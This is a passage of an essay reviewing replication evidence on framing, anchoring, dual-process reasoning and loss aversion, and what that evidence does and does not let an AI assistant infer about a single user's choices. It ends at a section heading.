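Few replication records in psychology are this good, but an assistant still can't learn much about one user from them. In the pandemic survey, the wording moved the share choosing the sure program by 30 percentage points. Of every 100 people who read about lives saved, 66 chose the sure program. If that wording never pushed anyone away from the sure program, 37 of those 66 would have chosen it under either wording. An assistant that attributed such a choice to the wording would be wrong more than half the time.

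### What the wording leaves out

The standard problem describes the sure programs incompletely. The description of Program A includes the 200 people saved but omits the other 400, and some readers take it to mean that at least 200 will live. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much this matters by giving 1,697 American adults four problems about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and an investment. With the usual wording, people chose the risky option 24% of the time in the gain version and 48% in the loss version. When both options spelled out the good and bad outcomes, the figures were 25% and 35%, so full descriptions removed more than half of the effect.

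Earlier studies usually found that full descriptions eliminated the framing effect, but most had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison. With 50 people in each group making one choice each, a study would detect a difference between choice rates of 25% and 35% only about one time in five, so many of those null results could be false negatives.

DeKay could also make the effect much larger, or reverse it, by choosing which half of each option to mention. In one loss version, the sure option mentioned only the people who would die and the risky option only the chance that nobody would. People took the risk 82% of the time. In a gain version that mentioned only the people saved for sure and the chance of saving nobody, they took the risk 11% of the time. Other pairings made people more willing to gamble in the gain version than in the loss version (62% against 21%). Prospect theory has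 no rule for a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved", so it can't predict these results. Theories in which people respond to how good or bad each description sounds predict them better. An assistant could weaken the effect by supplying the missing half of each description, without judging the user's choice.

### Attribute and goal framing

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which one option is certain and the other is a gamble. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, finds strong and consistent evidence for the framing effect. A meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias gave d = 0.52, close to the Many Labs figure. In another project, researchers varied what was at stake, the amount, the probabilities and the layout, and the wording still shifted choices by about 26 percentage points on average. The size of the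 effect depends on the task, with averages ranging from 0.16 to 0.91 across experimental features.

Attribute framing describes a single feature in positive or negative terms, for example by calling ground beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Most studies find that people give better ratings when the label is positive, but few meta-analyses exist. Kühberger knew of one, which combined 25 studies of food. The label had a large effect on people's attitudes to the food (d = 0.82) and almost none on what they intended to do (d = 0.05). Other research suggests that the effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product. An AI assistant would be going well beyond this evidence if it assumed that a "90% fat-free" label had tricked its user into buying something.

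In goal framing, a message stresses either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. A leaflet might say that screening finds cancers early, or that people who skip it risk finding them late. Health campaigns have often preferred the second kind, on the theory that people give more weight to losses than to gains. The evidence for this is weak. Kühberger reports meta-analytic effects of about d = 0.10 on persuasion. In 24 randomized trials on cancer, messages about losses somewhat increased screening and similar behavior in the short run but did not change attitudes or intentions. Among studies of sustainable consumption, positive messages worked better in 12 and negative ones in 10. "Framing" is therefore too broad a category for an assistant to act on, because evidence for one kind does not carry over to another.

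### The other textbook problems

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 findings, each in about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and had the procedures peer-reviewed before collecting data. The table combines their results for problems of choice and judgment with those from the first Many Labs project, and includes one priming study for comparison. A negative d means the effect ran opposite to the original.

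| Finding | What differed between the groups | Original d | Replication d | People in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | A high or low number came before an estimate | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 5,284 to 5,627 |
| Less-is-better | A gift was a costly scarf or a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 7,646 |
| Gambler's fallacy | A man rolled three sixes, or two sixes and a three | 0.69 | 0.61 | 5,942 |
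| Disease problem | Options described lives saved or deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 | 6,271 |
| Saving $5 | The discount was on a cheap or costly item | 0.88 | 0.40 | 7,228 |
| Sunk cost | A football ticket was paid for or free | 0.23 | 0.27 | 6,330 |
| Incidental anchor | A phone was called P97 or P17 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 6,826 |
| Heat priming | Scrambled sentences were about heat or cold | 0.31 | −0.03 | 4,204 |
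| Affect and risk | A kiss or $50 was certain or had a 1% chance | 0.74 | −0.08 | 7,218 |
| Choosing or rejecting | Jurors awarded or denied custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 7,901 |

Anchoring produced by far the largest effects. Participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was clearly too high or too low. The apparent increase over the original effect may mean little, because the original figure is an average over 15 questions in a different design.

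The $5 problem tests mental accounting, which is sorting money into mental categories and judging each one separately. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, people imagined buying one item for $15 and another for $125, and could save $5 on one of them by driving 20 minutes to another store. When the saving was on the $15 item, 68% would make the trip, compared with 29% when it was on the $125 item. In the replication, the figures were 49% and 32%. The original d in the table is converted from the odds ratio. The less-is-better effect also depends on a comparison within a category. People thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is little for a coat.

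In the sunk cost problem, participants imagined holding a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day, and were slightly more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket. The difference was significant in only half of the 36 samples. With about 176 people in the average sample, an effect of 0.27 would reach significance a little less than half the time, so the mixed results are about what one would expect if the effect were the same in every sample.

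Other researchers have tested classic problems that neither project included. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) offered a small payment for the correct answer, fewer people made the mistake. Fewer still made it when they could discuss the problem in pairs or threes, but some people still got it wrong. This problem has the clearest standard of correctness of any discussed here, so an assistant could safely point out the error.

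People often choose one gamble over another and then say they would pay more for the one they turned down, a pattern called preference reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that this finding was wrong but ended up confirming it, as Thaler and Imas recount in their article for Chicago Booth.

The basic pattern of the endowment effect is easy to reproduce, and researchers disagree mainly about its cause. In a 1990 paper by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while buyers offered $2.87. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap for mugs disappeared once participants had practice and training in the pricing procedure. That would mean the gap came from misunderstanding the experiment rather than from attachment to the mug. But Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea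 Kübler later repeated that study and still found a gap.

### Findings that shrank or disappeared

The failures in the table were clear. In the study of incidental anchors, people guessed what share of a new phone's sales would come from their own region. The original 207 participants guessed 58% on average when the phone was called the P97 and 52% when it was called the P17. In the replication, the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%. The original researchers had used paper questionnaires in case the number keys on a keyboard also acted as anchors. Klein and colleagues therefore used paper at 11 sites, with 1,112 people, and found a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction.

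The custody problem was supposed to show that people look for good features when they choose and bad features when they reject. Participants decided between an average parent and one with both stronger advantages and stronger drawbacks. In the original study, 64% of those asked who should get custody picked the second parent, as did 55% of those asked who should be denied it. If people rejected whichever parent they wouldn't choose, these figures would add up to 100%, but they came to 119%. In the replication they came to 93%, a small effect in the opposite direction. In another study, with only 40 participants, 35% preferred a kiss from a favorite movie star to $50 when the prize was certain, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it. In the replication, with 7,218 people, the figures were 51% and 47%.

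Choice overload is the idea that too many options put people off choosing. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made it famous with a study (2000) in which they set up a tasting table with 6 or 24 jams in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30% bought jam after the small display and 3% after the large one. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, though results varied widely between studies. In a later meta-analysis, Alexander Chernev and colleagues argued that large selections do cause overload when options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. This evidence doesn't support an assistant that cuts every list of hotels to five to protect its user from overload, because it would first need some sign that the user was struggling to choose.

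The identifiable victim effect is the supposed tendency to give more to help one named person than many people described by statistics. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants could give away up to $5. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no such difference. This result weakens the best-known evidence for the effect, though it doesn't rule out the effect in other kinds of appeal.

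### Thaler and Imas's defense of the core findings

In their 2025 book *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas revisit the findings in Thaler's "Anomalies" columns. They retested most of the major ones and put the results, instructions and code online. Their article for Chicago Booth lists loss aversion, the endowment effect, social preferences and hyperbolic discounting (giving extra weight to immediate rewards) among the results that held up.

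Thaler and Imas credit this record partly to large effects, such as cooperation in public goods games, where about half of participants contribute to a shared pot when a purely selfish player would give nothing. They also credit openness, since experimental economists attached their instructions and data to their papers, and Kahneman and Tversky printed their questions in full. Finally, researchers who extended a finding usually ran the original experiment again as the comparison condition. After Vernon Smith reported in 1988 that price bubbles form in laboratory markets, Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore tested whether bubbles still formed among people who had already traded in such a market. Leading journals published this kind of work, which gave other researchers a good reason to do it. Thaler and Imas add that people who expect others to repeat their experiments are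 less tempted to fudge the data.

Thaler picked the topics of the columns, and he and Imas say that those topics involved large departures from standard theory. Their successful replications are therefore good evidence for the findings on that list, but weaker evidence for the many other biases an assistant might look for. *Many Labs 2* offers a rough comparison, because other people chose its contents. It included five written problems about choosing or valuing things, and only two of them replicated (the $5 saving and the less-is-better effect). Five is a very small sample, and Klein and colleagues did not choose at random either, but two out of five is far below the success rate Thaler and Imas describe.

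Li and Feldman's *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* is a fairer test, because Thaler chose the problems and someone else ran them. They took 17 problems from his 1999 review of mental accounting and gave each to about 500 of their 1,007 American participants. In one problem, participants say whether they would still pay $10 to see a play after losing either a $10 ticket or a $10 bill. Li and Feldman found support for 11 of the problems, mixed support for three and none for the other three. That is a respectable result, and it includes some of the best-known problems in the field, but about a third of the list did not clearly replicate.

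Li and Feldman's experience also qualifies the point about openness. Several of the original problems were reported without basic details such as the sample size. When they started, they knew of no published replication of Thaler's own work that was independent, preregistered and large enough to be reliable. Rerunning an experiment as a comparison condition is a useful check, but researchers are more likely to build on a finding that has worked for them, and those who can't reproduce it may move on.

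The argument from large effects is sound if it refers to effects that many studies have found, but the size reported by a single study is a poor guide to whether an effect will replicate. The kiss experiment originally had a d of 0.74, but the effect vanished in the replication. The football ticket experiment originally had a d of 0.23, which was not quite significant, and the replication found an effect of almost the same size.

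### Why some kinds of experiment hold up better

The anchoring questions and the phone experiment both test whether an irrelevant number can influence a judgment, but the anchoring effect is very large and the phone effect is close to zero. People had to read the anchoring number as a possible answer before giving their own. In the phone experiment, the number was part of a product name and could matter only if it affected an estimate of something else.

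Experiments that use mood or surroundings usually depend on this kind of indirect influence. In the heat-priming study, scrambled sentences about heat were supposed to make people think of warmth and therefore worry more about global warming. If either step fails, the effect disappears. In a similar case listed by FORRT, a study of 40 people found that reminders of cleanliness made them judge moral offenses less harshly (d = −0.60), but a replication with 208 people found almost no effect (d = −0.01). Failed replications of such experiments are also easier to dispute. The heat replication, for example, left out an opening question about the day's temperature and a ten-minute delay. A defender of the disease problem would have few such details to point to, because the experiment changes only the wording.

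The custody problem and the choice between a kiss and $50 were also written questions, but they failed to replicate. Publishing the text of a question makes it easy for other people to test the finding, but doesn't make the finding true. People have been testing the disease problem this way for more than 40 years. The problems that are still in textbooks after so much testing are a selected group, but much of the selection was based on whether they replicated.

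Differences between groups of participants explain little of the variation in replication results. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the effect being tested accounted for about three-quarters of that variation, and the sample for less than 1%. *Many Labs 2*, designed to include more varied samples, also found that results depended more on the effect than on where researchers tested it. This makes it harder to blame a failed replication on the choice of participants.

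A change in the task can matter far more than a change of participants. Thaler and Imas warn that an effect can replicate reliably and still vary greatly in size between settings. The sunk cost effect appeared when people imagined holding a football ticket, but it reversed when Negrini, Riedl and Wibral had people make real investments.

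## Experiments on fast and slow thinking

The classic problems show which answers people give, but not how they reach them. The best-known explanation is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. In the version Kahneman popularized, fast thinking supplies an answer by default, and a bias results when slow thinking does not correct it. This suggests that a bias-correcting assistant could use a mild remedy, asking the user to slow down and think again without deciding whether the choice is a mistake.

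Researchers can test the theory by changing how much slow thinking people do. If slow thinking corrects errors, people should make more errors under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, and fewer when prompted to reflect.

### The bat and the ball

In the standard test problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. Shane Frederick included this problem in his Cognitive Reflection Test (2005), along with two others of the same kind. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, but the tempting answer is 24.

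*Slower is not always better* reports that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than the tempting wrong one, as the theory predicts. But a slow response alone doesn't show that a person corrected an error, because they may have spent the time checking an answer that was right from the start.

Experiments on logical arguments provide better evidence. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, describe a study in which people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and 71% of people accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich. In later experiments, time pressure or a memory task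 made people rely more on whether a conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. Evans and Stanovich point out that if these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, which could have weakened the influence of both belief and logic.

Limiting people's ability to deliberate usually has a modest effect on their accuracy. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) cites one of the largest studies, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which such limits lowered accuracy from 62% to 52% across a wide range of classic bias problems. If the limits never helped anyone, about five in six of the answers that were correct without them didn't depend on the extra thinking, although some of those may have been lucky guesses.

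### A font that was supposed to make people think

These experiments reduce thinking time, but an assistant would try to increase it. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that getting people to think more could be very easy. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, half of them in a hard-to-read font. Those students solved an average of 2.45 of the three problems, compared with 1.90 for the others (d = 0.71). The researchers proposed that people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

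*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among more than 7,300 people, the average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so even the most favorable value was less than a tenth of the original difference. By then, more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestsellers, including *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, had cited the 2007 result.

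In the original data, nearly the whole effect came from a problem about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. The font made no real difference to the bat-and-ball problem, which 75% solved in the difficult font and 80% in the normal one. The normal-font group's score on the widget problem was probably unusually low, since half of another sample of 300 Princeton students solved that problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the normal-font group had done as well as that sample, the original result would not have been close to significant (p = 0.36).

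Alter and his co-authors later proposed that the font helps only people who can benefit from more thought. But Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale undergraduates, or among people who could solve all three problems after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit at any level of numerical skill. The difficult font slowed people down from about 50 seconds to 53, but they may have spent the extra time reading. The null result is therefore evidence against the font as a way to induce reflection, but much weaker evidence about whether reflection would have helped.

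### Does intuition make people generous?

Dual-process theory has also inspired claims about choices with no correct answer. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that cooperation is intuitive and that deliberation makes people more selfish. In one experiment, students in groups of four each received $4 and chose how much to put in a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. Each dollar contributed returned only 50 cents to the giver, but if everyone gave everything, each person ended up with $8. Half of the students had to decide within 10 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least that long.

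Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The result depended on whether they counted the 66% of people under time pressure who took too long.

| Who is included | Original: extra giving under time pressure | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 percentage points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who kept to the time rule | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |

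The original report used the second method, which can mislead. Suppose a third of people naturally decide quickly and give 65% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 50%. Suppose also that time pressure has no effect on anyone. Excluding the slow people from the time-pressure group leaves an average of 65%. In the other group, almost everyone obeys the instruction to wait, so few people are excluded and the average is 55%. The exclusions alone produce the 10-point difference.

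Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people who missed the deadline never received the treatment, so including them dilutes a real effect. This concern is reasonable, but the data don't support it well. If time pressure had raised giving by 10 points among the third who complied and had not affected the rest, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points. That is above the interval Bouwmeester and colleagues report for all participants, which runs from −2.6 to 1.9.

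A better solution is to get people to comply. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let 935 British participants practice with the response slider and withheld task earnings from anyone who broke the time rule. Compliance was high. With the original instructions and no one excluded, people under time pressure gave 7.4 points more. Isler and colleagues regard this as the first independent support for the hypothesis from a time-pressure experiment. But the interval runs from −0.2 to 15.1, so the effect could be large or negligible.

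The wider literature offers little support. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues combined 82 experiments, with 29,087 participants in total. They found a small positive effect, but it was no longer detectable when they left out the six experiments that encouraged participants to rely on emotion over reason. Telling people to follow their emotions may also hint at what the experimenter hopes to see. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 22 studies of altruism and found an average effect very close to zero.

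De Neys notes that other researchers had used the same kind of theory to predict the opposite, that people are selfish by impulse and need deliberation to be generous. Dual-process theory doesn't specify which choice is intuitive, so the failure of either prediction does not refute it. An assistant that delayed a donation to protect its user from an impulse would have no reliable evidence about whether impulse makes people more or less generous.

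### Answering the same problem twice

Comparing rushed people with unhurried ones can't show whether a given person corrected a mistake, so researchers use the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical procedure. Participants briefly see a grid of nine squares with dots in four of them, and must remember the pattern. A reasoning problem then appears, and they have a few seconds (three, for one set of problems) to give the first answer that comes to mind. Next, they pick out the dot pattern from four alternatives. Finally, they answer the same problem again with no time limit and nothing to remember. The deadline and the memory task are meant to minimize deliberation in the first answer.

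*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that the vast majority of people who were right after rethinking had been right at first. De Neys reports the same pattern for the bat-and-ball problem and other classic tasks. Some people do change a wrong answer to a right one, but they are the exception. This is evidence against the view that reflection works mainly by correcting intuition, because if it did, most people who finished with the right answer would have started with a wrong one.

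Even people who answer wrongly often show some sensitivity to the correct answer. In another problem, people win a prize if they draw a red marble, and they choose between a tray with 1 red marble in 10 and a tray with 9 in 100. The small tray is better (10% against 9%), but many choose the large one because it holds more red marbles. People who make this kind of mistake tend to be slower and less confident than when the tray with more red marbles also offers the better odds, as it would if the large tray held 11. Most studies find this, though some don't.

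One objection is that a quick thinker might deliberate a little even in three seconds. Researchers have shortened the deadlines and made the patterns harder to remember, and the results have typically stayed the same. De Neys concedes that this can never settle the matter, because the theory doesn't specify where intuition ends and deliberation begins. But the earlier experiments supporting the theory used the same kinds of constraint, so a defender can't easily dismiss the newer results on these grounds while accepting the earlier ones.

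### Whether two types of thinking exist

Some critics reject the division between fast and slow thinking. Lists of the two types usually call one fast, unconscious, effortless and automatic, and the other slow, conscious, effortful and controlled. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together. (Bargh also led the corridor experiment on priming.) Their example, quoted in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem. It is intentional, since it comes to mind only if a person is trying to solve the problem, but uncontrollable, since no experiment has found a way to make people think of 8 or 13 cents first.

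Evans and Stanovich had already accepted that the features in the long lists don't reliably occur together. They define slow thinking as thinking that requires working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and that lets people reason about hypothetical situations. Fast thinking, in their account, needs little working memory and runs automatically once something triggers it. Speed and accuracy often accompany one type but don't define it. They also call it a fallacy that fast thinking causes all errors and slow thinking always leads to correct answers.

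Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature is useless for prediction unless it correlates with something else, and that the theory's defenders keep describing fast thinking as quick and undemanding. Imperfect correlations would be enough to predict averages, so the theory can survive this objection, but someone has to measure the correlations. The dispute matters for AI assistants because they can time a user's clicks but can't observe working memory. Even on Evans and Stanovich's account, a quick purchase doesn't show that the buyer relied on intuition, let alone that the purchase was a mistake.

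### De Neys's revised model

The older theory also has trouble explaining how people know when to start deliberating. If they need slow thinking to notice that an intuition is wrong, they must already be deliberating. De Neys avoids this circularity by assuming that fast thinking can produce several competing intuitions, including the correct one. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions. Deliberation begins when U rises above a threshold. It then changes the strengths and stops when U falls back below the threshold.

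Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the number of red marbles gives someone an intuition of strength 0.8 in favor of the large tray. If the intuition about proportions has a strength of 0.3, U is 0.5 and the person answers wrongly without stopping to think. If years of schooling have raised the strength of that intuition to 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person deliberates. Deliberation may then lead to the right answer, but De Neys stresses that people also use it to justify the wrong one.

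The model fits the two-response results, but those results helped inspire it, so new predictions are a better test. *The Dual Process model* (2025) compared it with the classic theory by asking people under mental load whether someone had caused a side effect intentionally. The researchers expected load to strengthen the usual tendency to see harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, but only part of the predicted pattern appeared. Sherman and Klein (2023) question whether the model is simple enough and whether any result could refute it. That concern is serious as long as researchers infer the strengths from the same answers the model is meant to explain.

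### Asking users to think slower

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* found that both people and language models favored deliberation, so a prompt to slow down may be popular. The evidence that deliberation improves answers is strongest for problems with a definite solution, a tempting wrong answer and a rule the user already knows. Adequate time raised accuracy on such problems by about 10 percentage points, but only in comparison with people whom the experimenters had rushed or distracted. This supports removing a countdown timer from a checkout page more than adding a delay for someone who already had plenty of time. There is also some evidence for pausing before believing the news, since Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) found that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

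Extra time does little for a user who doesn't know how to solve the problem. In two of the font experiments, Meyer and colleagues told people that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Only 2,145 of 5,325 people then had all three problems right. An assistant would probably help more by pointing out that a 10-cent ball brings the total to $1.20. The effects of teaching may also last longer than those of a pause. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2021 that training can improve people's intuitive answers.

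The case for having an AI assistant time its interventions by the user's mental state is weak. Ego depletion theory predicted that exerting self-control would reduce people's capacity for slow thinking, but brief tasks had almost no effect in the large replications. Hard-to-read fonts failed to prompt slow thinking, but a font is a much cruder prompt than a well-aimed question from an AI system, so better prompts could still work.

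These experiments give no reason to treat the second answer as more correct than the first when a choice depends on taste, generosity or willingness to take risks. The owner of the falling shares might think for another hour and just find better arguments for keeping them.

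## How large loss aversion is, and how many people show it

An assistant that sees a user turn down a good risk might attribute the refusal to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. To correct for it, the assistant would need to know how strong the effect is and whether this user has it, but researchers still disagree about its size and how many people show it.

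### Reading λ from a coin flip

Prospect theory assigns each outcome x, counted as a gain or loss from a reference point, a subjective value v(x):

- v(x) = x^ρ for gains (x ≥ 0)
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for losses (x < 0)

The exponent ρ sets how quickly extra dollars lose their impact, and at ρ = 1 every extra dollar counts the same. The coefficient λ is the weight on losses relative to equal gains. People are loss averse if their λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1.

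Suppose someone is offered a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $3, and gets nothing if they refuse. With ρ = 1, the flip is attractive if 6 is greater than 3λ, that is, if λ is below 2. (Prospect theory also lets people distort probabilities, but this cancels out if they distort the chances of winning and losing equally.) Someone who would risk $2 to win $6 but refuses to risk $3 therefore has a λ between 2 and 3. The answers don't narrow it down further, so researchers need a convention for choosing a value. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) uses the lowest possible value, 2. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) averages the two limits, which gives 2.5 for the same answers.

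The estimate of loss aversion that economists quote most often is 2.25, from a 1992 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the median for 25 graduate students at elite universities who made hypothetical choices, and that the 1992 paper gave no measure of how much the students varied. Simulations of financial markets still use 2.25.

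### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. In the version they published in 2024, the mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart combined 19 estimates from 17 articles and got 1.31. Yechiam and Dana Zeif (2025) reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data. For bets with equal-sized gains and losses, presented in no particular order, they found a λ of 1.07, which Yechiam and Tarabeih report was not significantly different from 1.

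| Meta-analysis | Evidence | λ | Prize needed to risk $100 on a coin flip (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | All reported estimates they could find | 1.955 | $196 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | Raw data from experiments with mixed bets | 1.31 | $131 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Symmetric, unordered bets from the first data set | 1.07 | $107 |

The teams disagree partly because they included different studies. Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated λ, including studies of stock prices, transport surveys and television game shows, and used the figures as published. Walasek and colleagues accepted only published experiments on bets that combined a gain with a loss, and whose raw data they could obtain. They then fitted the same version of prospect theory to all the data. Only six of their 19 estimates showed significant loss aversion.

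Averaging also raises the figure, because λ is a ratio. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) gives the example of one person who weights losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who does the opposite (λ = 0.5). Their biases are equal and opposite, but their average λ is 1.25. The median estimate in Brown and colleagues' data was 1.69, well below the mean. Selective publication may also inflate the figure, since both large meta-analyses found some signs of such selection. The economists Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper complained in 2012 that colleagues had viewed estimates far from 2 "with great suspicion" ever since the 1992 paper.

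About 94% of the 607 estimates were above 1. Most of these estimates describe a whole sample, and a sample can have an average above 1 even if a third or more of its members are loss tolerant, so the 94% is not the share of people who are loss averse.

None of this explains why the same data set gave a λ of 1.955 overall but 1.07 for symmetric, unordered bets. Brown and colleagues found that few of the design features they recorded were strongly related to λ, but experiments that directly vary the list of bets suggest that symmetry, at least, has a large effect on it.

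### How the list of bets changes the answer

In 2007 Sabrina Tom and colleagues offered people coin flips with losses of up to $20 and gains of up to $40, and found a median λ of 1.93. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, suspected that the difference between the two ranges had produced this result. According to a theory called decision by sampling, people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have seen. A $10 loss and a $20 gain are each in the middle of their range. If people treat the two as equivalent, λ will come out at about 2, even if they have no general tendency to weight losses more heavily.

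Walasek and Stewart therefore randomly assigned people to different ranges. The median λ among the 323 people analyzed in the first experiment was as follows:

| | Losses up to $20 | Losses up to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains up to $20 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gains up to $40 | 1.79 | 1.02 |

A repeat with new participants gave nearly the same pattern. The statistical model allowed for a general tendency to accept or refuse bets, so reluctance to gamble can't explain the pattern. The theory did less well with ranges of $20 and $60. λ rose to 2.28 when gains had the wider range, but it was 1.01 when losses did, although the theory predicted a value well below 1. In a laboratory test with real money and 82 people, λ was 1.23 even with equal ranges, so a little loss aversion remained. *Losing my loss aversion* (Rakow, Cheung and Restelli, 2020) also varied the ranges. About three-quarters of the participants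 who had seen large gains and small losses were loss averse, while most of those who had seen the reverse were loss tolerant.

Everyday experience could also make people loss averse outside the laboratory. Walasek and Stewart note that bank accounts show more small withdrawals than small deposits, so a given sum ranks higher among the losses people remember than among the gains. But if λ depends on what someone has recently seen, it is poorly suited to be a fixed setting in a user's profile.

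The wording of the choice can also raise λ. Most experiments ask people to accept or reject a bet. Rejecting it leaves them where they were, so anyone who declines out of inertia looks loss averse. Zeif and Yechiam compared this format with a choice between the bet and an option labeled "get 0". For bets of a few dollars, the average λ was 1.00 when people accepted or rejected the bet and 0.84 when they chose between the two options. This difference is much smaller than the one the ranges produced.

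### The reply to the critics

To address such doubts, Mrkva and colleagues studied 17,720 people in five samples, one of European car buyers and four of American households. More than 3,000 of them were millionaires, for whom the sums at stake were trivial. The researchers found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, even for coin flips with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss of between €2 and €7. It was weaker in people with more relevant knowledge. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort.

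With these samples, loss aversion could no longer be dismissed as peculiar to students, but the lists of bets were lopsided. In one list, people could win $100 and lose at most $100. Refusing every bet implied a λ of at least 10, while accepting every bet set the lower limit for λ at 0. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers would therefore give an average λ of 3.47, so careless answers on such a list look much like strong loss aversion.

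Zeif and Yechiam first repeated the original procedure with 400 people online and got the original result: only 23% accepted an even chance to win or lose $6. Presenting the bets in random order, instead of with steadily rising losses, lowered the average λ for the small bets from 1.59 to 1.32. They then ran five studies with 2,001 people, using random order and losses that ranged equally far above and below the gain. In the first, 51% accepted the $6 bet. FORRT's catalogue lists *Moderating Loss Aversion* as "mixed", which seems fair, since the finding replicated but its interpretation did not hold when the design changed.

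The size of the bet also mattered. In one study, 64% accepted an even chance to win or lose $10, 50% did so for $20, and 35% for $40. When losses averaged $100, λ was about 1.5. This pattern is a problem for prospect theory as well as for its critics. If a bet wins or loses the same amount x, its value depends on x^ρ − λx^ρ, which is positive when λ is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, whatever the size of x. People who take the $10 bet should therefore also take the $40 one. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but loss aversion did not reappear when people were paid. In the paid study, 69% took the $6 bet, though they may have been bolder because they were risking money the researchers had just given them.

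A later test, *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, found significant loss aversion at both small and high stakes, with only a slight and usually insignificant drop at small ones. The dispute over small bets is therefore unresolved. But that test estimated λ at between 1.25 and 1.45, so even a result in favor of loss aversion gives losses much less extra weight than the 1992 estimate of 2.25. An assistant that assumed 2.25 would overcorrect the average user.

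### Loss tolerance in the general population

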